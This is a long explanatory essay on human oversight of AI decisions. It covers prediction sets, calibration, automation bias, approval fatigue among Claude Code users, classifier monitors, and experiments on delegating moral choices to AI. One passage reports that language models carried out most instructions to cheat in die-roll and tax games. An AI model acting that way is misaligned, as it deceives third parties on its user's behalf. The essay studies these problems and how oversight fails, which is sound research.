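A system that is unsure can also narrow the options and let the person choose. It can offer a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers that gets longer when the system is less certain. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, sets a cutoff from past cases. To build lists of bacteria that might be causing an infection, engineers could take 1,000 past patients whose records they had not used to train the model. They would then check the score the model gave the true bacterium in each case, and set the cutoff so that about 95% of those scores pass. For a new patient, the system lists every bacterium whose score passes the cutoff, perhaps one in an easy case and five in a hard one.

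About 95% of such lists will contain the right answer if new patients resemble the old ones. But this is an average, and the rate might be 98% for common infections and only 60% for a rare one.

It is also unclear how a doctor should use the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined. If the doctor has reliable probabilities for three bacteria, they can calculate whether a drug that covers all three is worth its extra side effects. A list of the three doesn't contain enough information for that calculation. The doctor may have other evidence, such as something the patient said, but then the result depends on how well they combine it with the list.

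*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of shortlists of actions with 1,600 people playing a wildfire game. On each turn, the player chose which burning square to put out in a forest of 100 squares. An AI scored the burning squares, and the player could choose only from those that scored close enough to the best one. The researchers varied this cutoff, so the lists ranged from those offering little or no choice to those including every burning square.

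With the best setting, players did 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The best lists were fairly narrow, with squares scoring no more than about a tenth of the full scale below the top one. People seem to have helped by choosing between options the AI rated as nearly equal. This is encouraging because the AI alone was already much better than unaided players. But the game was simple, and players could not choose a square the AI had left out, even if leaving it out was a mistake.

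When several experts are available, the system can also choose whom to ask. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses prediction sets to choose whose answers to combine for each image. In simulations with recorded human answers, this method was more accurate than simpler ways of selecting people.

### Where the rule breaks down

All these methods need a reasonable value for *p*. A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Overconfidence can cause large losses. Suppose a machine assigns a probability of 0.95 to its answers but is right only 85% of the time. With B = 10, L = 90, h = 0.95 and c = 2, it will act alone, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.93. Over 1,000 decisions it will lose 5,000 points, whereas asking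 every time would have gained 3,000.

Engineers can often reduce overconfidence by *temperature scaling*, which means dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. Engineers choose the constant that fits best on cases they held back from training. They can also check a system after it is in use. *From Alarms to Probabilities* describes a system that detects faults in industrial machines from their vibrations. Reviewers examined samples of its alarms at each level of risk, and the probabilities of a real fault come from those reviews, corrected for the reviewers' errors.

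Calibration isn't enough, though. The system's probabilities also need to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is right 69% of the time and always states a probability of 0.69 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to pass on. In Xu's experiment, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the questions about deception.

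Unfamiliar cases are harder because engineers estimate both *p* and *h* from past cases. One of Pathak and Krishna's classifiers identified why the robot had failed to place an object with 99.8% accuracy, but only 60.5% when the camera was at an angle missing from its training data, because it had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture. Calibrating it on the old camera angles would have made its probabilities look excellent without revealing this problem. The theory of learning to defer has the same weakness. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis assumes a fixed mix of cases and doesn't cover changes in how the experts behave. A system could ask whenever a case looks unlike its training data, but the case may be unfamiliar to the doctor too.

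People may also dispute the values. A patient with only one kidney might set L much higher than the hospital does, and the rule can't determine who is right. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. In the dosing example, everyone who counts kidney damage as more than two-thirds as important as a cure should prefer 240 mg, whether they would give it 70 points or 200. So software could show the point at which its choice would change, and people would only have to settle disagreements that span it. This won't satisfy someone who thinks the values at stake can't be put on one scale.

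Finally, the rule treats *h* as the person's own accuracy, but automation bias can make it depend partly on the machine's. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, showing people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but they improved significantly only on questions the model had got right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who worked with AI teammates gave a final answer different from both AI responses only 7.7% of the time. They usually had good reason to follow the AI, since they got little more than a third of the questions right by themselves, but people who habitually agree with the AI are less useful as a check on it.

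To see how this changes the rule, suppose the reviewer accepts the recommendation without thought a fraction *w* of the time and otherwise judges independently. Their real accuracy is then wp + (1 − w)h, and the machine should act alone when

p > h − c/((1 − w)(B + L))

With the original numbers and *w* = 0.6, the threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.90. The more often reviewers simply agree, the less reason there is to ask them, and asking a reviewer who always agrees takes time without changing the decision. A hospital could instead have the doctor choose a dose before seeing the software's recommendation, which should make *w* smaller but would take more of the doctor's time.

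## What human approval adds once the computer recommends

A person who approves a machine's recommendations makes the results more accurate by correcting wrong ones and less accurate by overruling right ones. Let *p* again be the chance that the machine is right. If the reviewer corrects a fraction *d* of its mistakes and spoils a fraction *f* of its right answers, approval raises accuracy when

d/f > p/(1 − p)

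If the software is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only by being more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to be above 99. So a reviewer who improved the results of an early version may make those of a later, more accurate version worse, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before. The ratio needed also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For example, if letting a wrong drug dose through is 20 times as bad as blocking a right one, a reviewer of the 99% software needs a ratio of only about five.

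### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a doctor overlooks failing kidneys because the dosing software gave no warning. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the machine's instruction without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it, as when a doctor approves a dose based on an obviously wrong weight.

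In one experiment, Skitka and Kathleen Mosier's group had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges were always accurate.

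The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one student followed none of them. Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68.

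The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. So it was worth having unless the mistakes it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as bad as those it prevented.

It is less clear that involving the students was worthwhile. Someone who always obeyed the aid would have got 88 events right. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but made about five mistakes on events where it was right, so they gained less than one event overall. The rule above required a ratio of 7.3, and theirs was about 8.3. They also had perfectly accurate instruments to check against, which few doctors or pilots have. On the other hand, they were novices earning course credit, and the joystick took up much of their attention.

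Experience may help less than one would hope. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire.

People who follow a computer's wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, an error of commission, may have seen that evidence and dismissed it, or may never have looked. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a flight on which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. When she told them how reliable each source was, they mostly followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that errors of commission come mainly from not looking. But a written scenario lacks the pressure of a cockpit,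 where people may also be quicker to dismiss what they see.

A recommendation can also influence people who check it. A doctor who sees "320 mg" first may adjust from that number instead of working out the dose from the patient's needs, a tendency psychologists call *anchoring*. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) reviews work on human oversight and cites experiments in which an algorithm's output changed how people weighed evidence and how confident they were.

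### The cases automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why these problems get worse as automation improves. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. In a chemical plant, the operator who used to run the process now watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because the plant is already malfunctioning, but the operator has had less practice.

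Physical skills fade without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. When very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

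Bainbridge argued that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, a person can't use that same judgment to tell whether the computer chose correctly. They can only ask whether its choice looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That seems too strong as a general rule, because checking is sometimes much easier than choosing. A nurse who can't calculate a gentamicin dose can still see that the software has a patient's weight wrong. But the argument applies well to a system that takes into account more than the reviewer can follow in the time available.

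Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. Similar worries have been raised in aviation and medicine. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported, based on a study, that pilots who relied too much on automation could lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of human factors in that procedure, warns that a system might help doctors detect more lesions but make them less vigilant when they work without it.

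One remedy is to let operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, and another is practice on a simulator. Neither prepares operators for an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. The systems that work best may therefore need the most spending on training, because people intervene in them least often.

### Does it matter whether the machine selects?

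Bainbridge's argument suggests that the more a machine normally does, the worse people will cope when it fails. The engineering psychologists Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and their colleagues call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014 they pooled 18 experiments that each compared systems with different amounts of automation. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (a correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34).

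The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected actions, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. If this is right, it is a good reason to leave selection to people even when software does all the analysis, because someone who has been making the choices will know more about the situation when the software fails. But only six experiments made this comparison, and not all of them measured how people coped when the software failed. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

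One of the 18 also supports a different conclusion. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task. People had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation when the machine had been choosing the actions, but they recovered badly from failures when it had been carrying them out.

The main challenge came from Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which used a more realistic setting, with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with automation, and the predicted disadvantage during failures did not appear. The two had already cited the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so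 they saw little reason to expect results from simple tasks to carry over.

In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the wrong thing had failed, because a valve in the plant had stuck while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. It would be surprising if working software made a stuck valve harder to handle. To test awareness, the experimenters asked crews which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

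The objection about the valve is strong enough that the nuclear experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect. But the evidence for the effect still comes mostly from students doing simple tasks, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. Both sides also studied software that stops working, which people can notice. Reviewers usually face wrong recommendations, which are harder to notice because they may look exactly like right ones.

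### People and AI against the better of the two

If human approval worked well, a person and an AI together would usually do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways could be compared. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

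*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises that the average combines two very different results. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The people did much better with the AI than without it, but the AI did better alone, which a comparison of only the first and last figures would miss.

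These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. The later results were less discouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

Newer evidence doesn't show that improvement continuing. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an analysis of generative AI covering 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier one (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers, so some errors probably remain. Results also varied enormously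 between experiments, so the average of −0.35 can't be used to predict the result at a particular hospital.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, found no significant difference between doctors with AI help and the AI alone. The doctors' odds of success were 1.24 times the AI's, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.45 to 3.44 times, so the doctors might have made the results much better or considerably worse.

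Automation bias can't explain all of the shortfall, because someone who always followed the better AI would perform as well as the AI. People must also be rejecting good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. A reviewer can thus trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others, and both mistakes lower the ratio *d*/*f*.

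### Approving what an AI agent does

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or so. Programmers who use AI agents may face approval requests all day, and their habits provide some field data. The AI company Anthropic designed its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that approving so many requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

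Anthropic at first reported that users approved 93% of requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* took this as an admission that approval wasn't working as a safeguard. The figure later rose to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of commands.

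Anthropic tested how people respond to commands known to be dangerous, and the software company Hyrax reports the results. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a model that flags risky commands, caught 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

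This is the clearest evidence here that people pay less attention as they approve more requests. It is weaker evidence that the classifier should replace the person, since a catch rate doesn't count harmless commands blocked by mistake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and says business customers who use the automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes. In August 2026 it made that mode the default on most of its subscription plans.

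Many users had already stopped approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners.

Experienced users may interrupt more because they have learned to watch the whole task and step in when it goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than approving every command. The rise may also be almost automatic, because someone who approves each step can refuse one and has less need to interrupt. Growing trust may not fully explain the change in settings. Anthropic points out that asking about every action was the default, so some users may just have been slow to choose the setting they wanted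 from the start. People who come back 750 times also probably liked working this way more than those who gave up.

### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers catch so little, laws that require them may do harm. Ben Green argued in a 2022 paper on public agencies that such laws "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". He observes that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption lawmakers have rarely examined. A rule may appear to satisfy legal and moral principles without improving any decision. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who approves its outputs, and avoid answering for the harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on Green's argument to criticize the phrase "human in the loop".

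People clearly do badly at the kind of review most organisations give them, which is frequent, repetitive and mostly uneventful, but that doesn't mean they can't review at all. The students in Skitka's study caught nearly half of the computer aid's failures, and people who were better than the AI at a task usually improved on its results.

The claim about legitimacy depends on something the experiments didn't measure, namely what agencies would do without the rule. If an agency would otherwise have dropped a flawed algorithm, a rule that lets it add a reviewer and carry on makes things worse. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches 14% of the mistakes is some protection for the people affected, provided that the reviewer doesn't spoil too many good decisions. Either way, Green's argument gives a strong reason to make agencies measure how many errors their reviewers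 catch before anyone relies on them. (Whether a weak review counts as human involvement in law is a separate matter.)

### Can better review answer the objection?

Defenders of approval can reply that most of these reviewers worked under poor conditions. One proposal is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, which should prevent anchoring and produces two separate opinions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, say that combining independent human and AI judgments with a statistical formula has often beaten both. But the combination of people and GPT-5-mini described earlier gained almost nothing.

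Letting the person combine their own judgment with the computer's recommendation is riskier. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. The extra work made the whole system perform worse than it did without the computer. So independent judgment probably suits a few important decisions with time to spare, such as whether to perform surgery, better than hundreds of routine ones.

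Planting errors, such as a wrong dose in the doctor's queue, is meant to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might avoid that, but it would also teach them that many alarming cases are only tests. Planted errors are more reliably useful for measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes. Anthropic could discover that its testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands only because it already knew which commands were dangerous. Counting approvals could not have revealed this. A hospital could measure its own *d* in the same way, as long as the planted doses could not reach patients.

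Reviewing fewer cases seems more promising. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people to check an AI's grading of 82 answers in 20 minutes. Those who checked every answer found it ineffective and frustrating. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users approve nearly every command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may well read plans more carefully, because there are fewer of them and each one matters more. But a plan is also easier to disagree with than a command, so the gap can't all be due to attention. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also favours giving people less to check. It found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers stress that this is only a correlation.

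Selective review can miss mistakes because somebody or something has to choose which cases are reviewed. If the software refers only its low-confidence cases, the reviewer never sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Adding a small random sample of the remaining cases would at least show how common those mistakes are.

Giving reviewers more time and real authority to refuse is the easiest remedy to defend, but evidence that it works is the hardest to find. Faas and colleagues cite a philosophical account in which reviewers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, know enough to see when they should, control their own conduct, and are motivated to do the job properly. Someone with 15 seconds per answer, or whose manager treats each refusal as a delay, may lack several of these. But time and authority don't make people check the computer's recommendations. In a second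 simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some to verify every instruction from the aid, showed some the word "Verify", and gave some a second crew member. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error.

Explaining automation bias to the students helped somewhat. Those who learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. The explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, perhaps because without an instruction they had nothing to check.

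Reviewers may also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's reasoning, the person and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by about 0.30. When people got only explanations, the pair fell short by 0.31. The first figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback. Feedback would also be hard to provide for many of the decisions that people most want to review. A doctor can find out within days whether a dose damaged a patient's kidneys,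 but an official who approves a refusal of benefits may never hear what happened to the applicant.

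## Why people hand over choices they find hard

People sometimes delegate a decision to avoid being the one who made it, rather than because someone else would make it better. Researchers have studied this for longer with human delegates than with machines, and the earlier results suggest what a machine would need to offer.

### Passing the blame to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A could also leave the choice to B, who also earned more from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the other two players could give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

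When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, players punished mainly B and hardly punished A. Players in A's position delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it wasn't. About 40% of Bs chose the unfair split, so an A who delegated could expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 5 for choosing the fair split. Choosing the unfair split earned A 9 points but risked losing up to 7.

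In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split with a probability of 0.4. Delegating to the die reduced A's punishment, but by less than delegating to a person did. If people think of a machine as a kind of die, delegating to it should therefore shift less blame than delegating to another person. But an AI system can evaluate the options, which a die can't, so people may treat it differently.

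People also avoid responsibility when they have no money to gain. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments on choices such as hotels, meals and business decisions, published by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham in 2016. People were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice made for someone else as one made for themselves. They cared little whether the delegate had relevant expertise. According to the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), they cared whether the delegate had the authority to take responsibility. They delegated less if they would still be officially responsible, and avoided delegating to people of lower status because they expected to be blamed anyway.

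In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams found in eight experiments that consumers delegate difficult choices whether or not the choice is important. They distinguish disappointment with an outcome from regret at having decided badly. Expecting either contributed to delegation, but only expected regret led to it directly. This makes sense because a friend who orders for you can't guarantee a good meal but can ensure that you weren't the one who picked a bad one.

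A computer has no status and no authority to take responsibility, which should make people less willing to hand choices to it. But it can spare them regret as well as a person can, since they won't have made the choice themselves.

### Aversion to machines in moral matters

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews earlier research, most of which suggests that people would rather keep machines out of moral decisions altogether. Bigman and Gray (2018) found this aversion in dilemmas about driving, law, medicine and war, even when the machine's decision turned out well. They attributed it to a belief that machines lack a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. In a laboratory experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018), people were reluctant to give an algorithm a task that affected someone else's pay. Observers also rewarded delegators less for choosing a machine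 than for choosing a person.

People can easily object to a machine making a moral decision when the alternative is that someone else makes it. Hüholt and Szech suspected that people would be more willing to use a machine when they would otherwise have to decide themselves. They cite a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider in which people interviewed about delegating a fictional layoff decision to an AI mainly wanted relief from responsibility.

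### A choice between two charities

In Hüholt and Szech's two experiments, 5,639 people faced a choice between two donations. Five dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation would buy a mosquito net for one child. Seven dollars to Helen Keller International would buy vitamin A for seven children. Unless the participant switched within 20 seconds, the money went to the malaria charity. Both donations help to prevent deaths among young children, and a participant could make only one. This is a mild form of *tragic choice*, a choice between moral claims that cannot all be met, in which every option leaves a wrong or a loss behind. (The philosopher John Danaher has defended giving some tragic choices to machines.)

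Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to a randomly picked participant, whose own choice would then count. Those offered the AI learned nothing about how it worked. Anyone who delegated never found out which charity got the money. The experimenters paid the donation for one in ten participants with a real choice.

The first study had 800 participants, mostly students. Of those who could delegate to an AI, 17% did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second study, which used much larger samples representative of Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Hüholt and Szech ran a further test with 592 Americans to see whether people delegated less to a person because they didn't want to burden a stranger. They assured some of them that the other participant had already decided and would have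 nothing more to do. This made almost no difference, as 11.6% delegated to a person with the assurance and 11.0% without it, while 18.6% delegated to the AI.

People who found the choice hard were much more likely to delegate it. In the second study, 16.8% of those who called it very easy delegated, compared with 41.0% of those who called it very difficult. In the first study, the figures were 9.8% and 23.7%. But participants rated the difficulty after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have justified avoiding the choice by calling it difficult.

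### Were they avoiding responsibility?

Hüholt and Szech think an AI makes it easier for people to hand over a moral choice with a clear conscience, because nobody knows quite how good it is at moral decisions and people can persuade themselves that it is good enough.

Their best evidence comes from the second study, in which some participants had a real choice and others only imagined one. Having a real choice raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%. Among participants who could delegate to an AI, it also raised ratings of AI's moral abilities from 2.63 to 2.81 on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate to a person, the rating was 2.47 whether the choice was real or imagined. Because the experimenters assigned people to these groups at random, the higher rating is unlikely to reflect views they already held. The rise was small, though, and the average stayed below the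 middle of the scale. People also gave the ratings after deciding, so they may have improved their opinion of the AI to fit what they had just done.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Most people kept the decision, including 72% of those in the second study who could have given it to an AI. Real stakes also lowered the share of people who delegated to another person, from 20.7% to 15.9%. If people feel more responsible when the money is real, a wish to escape responsibility should have raised that share. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel they should decide themselves if a human has to decide.

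Unpleasant wording made no clear difference either. In the first study, half the participants chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy instead of which charity to support. Steffel's results suggest that this should have increased delegation, but the rates were 12.6% and 11.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The number of people who delegated to a person doubled from 9 to 18, but these counts are too small to rely on. Delegation to the AI fell slightly.

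The reasons people gave also suggest that more of them delegated to the AI than to a person mainly because they expected it to decide better. In the first study, each kind of delegate was available to 400 participants, of whom 68 chose the AI and 27 chose another participant. Of the 68, 30 (44%) wrote that the AI would make a better decision and 13 (19%) mentioned handing over responsibility. Of the 27, one (4%) expected a better decision and 12 (44%) mentioned responsibility. Responsibility was therefore a reason for about 3% of each 400. The difference of 29 in the number who expected a better decision makes up most of the AI's lead of 41.

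If people's explanations are accurate, the AI mainly attracted those who thought it was more competent, and the number trying to escape responsibility hardly changed. But people may not have been entirely frank. In the second study, they mentioned handing over responsibility more often when the choice was imaginary, perhaps because it was less embarrassing to admit then.

Their faith in the AI also had little basis. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. People who delegated in the hope of a better decision therefore got an imitation of what those participants had chosen.

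### When the machine gets it wrong

In the charity experiments, no injured party could complain. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people who delegate to a machine are punished less when it fails. Each of the 149 participants tried to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another person for about half of them, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room.

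The person whose bonus was at stake could add up to 40 units (4 euros) to the decision-maker's pay or take up to 40 away. This person set an amount in advance for each combination of decision and outcome. The table shows the average amounts for failures.

| Available delegate | Decision-maker's own answer was wrong | Delegate's answer was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
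| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |

All four figures are rewards, so the leniency amounts to about 44 cents more for someone whose machine had failed. With the algorithm, the difference had a p-value of 0.041, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if delegating made no difference. With a human delegate, the p-value was 0.559. Feier and colleagues concluded that delegating to a machine, but not to a person, can help people avoid punishment.

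This doesn't follow, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two don't differ significantly from each other. The conclusion requires a direct test of the difference between 4.43 and 0.97. Based on the published p-values, that test would give a p-value of roughly 0.2, so chance could easily account for the difference. The experiment was also too small to rule out a real effect.

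Of the participants who could delegate to the machine, 56.2% did so, compared with 46.1% for the human delegate, a difference that was not significant. The clearest influence on delegation was how many puzzles people thought they had got wrong themselves. They delegated when they expected the delegate to do better, which is a good reason to delegate. The failure also differed from the unfair split in Zurich, because nobody had wanted the wrong answer.

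### Asking a machine to do something selfish

Some choices are hard because the profitable option is morally wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Participants saw the rolls privately, so they could lie. When they reported ten rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

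Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number. About half were honest when they chose a set of past reports to train the machine on. About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can claim they never asked the machine to lie. Some participants may honestly not have known what the machine would do, so the 15% figure probably overstates deliberate cheating, although not finding out can also be a way of cheating.

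In a second experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose whether to use the machine. About half did so with every method of instruction, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. The vague instructions seem to have changed what people asked for without making them more willing to delegate.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9% on average) than they told human agents to declare (85.0%). The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while four language models, all now old, carried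 out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. After trying both kinds of delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* provides better evidence that people use a machine to feel less responsible. Participants received $10 to divide with a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the task much longer, and those who did gave the stranger significantly less. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Of the four functions described earlier, it took over acting and left selecting to the person, so a hope that ChatGPT would choose better can't easily explain why people wanted to use it.

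Tontrup and Sprigman also had a comparison group use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having any intermediary. People who generally care more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT. They would feel worse about keeping the money, so they had more to gain from sharing the responsibility.

### More blame for the person beside the AI

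Observers can hold someone more responsible for an error when that person worked with an AI rather than a colleague, which is surprising if an AI takes some responsibility away from people. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. In the scenario, an investigation found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

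Participants gave the employee between 7 and 14 more points when the partner was an AI than when it was a human colleague. In the first study, people who imagined themselves in the job gave themselves 47.8 points when working with an AI and 40.8 when working with a colleague. Participants also saw the AI as less free to act on its own judgment, and in the study that measured this, that perception statistically accounted for just under half of the effect. All the scenarios were about bank loans, nobody faced real consequences, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

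The conflict may arise because people excuse themselves but not others. Someone making a decision has a motive to blame the machine that an observer lacks. Nyilasy's fourth study can be used to check this because some participants imagined being the employee, while others judged an employee called Jo.

| Who the employee was | Points with an AI | Points with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
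| The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

People judged themselves less harshly than they judged Jo, but the AI raised the human's share of the blame by about the same amount in both cases. So whether people were judging themselves or someone else doesn't explain the result, at least when they only imagine the role. A real employee whose job was at risk might be quicker to blame the AI.

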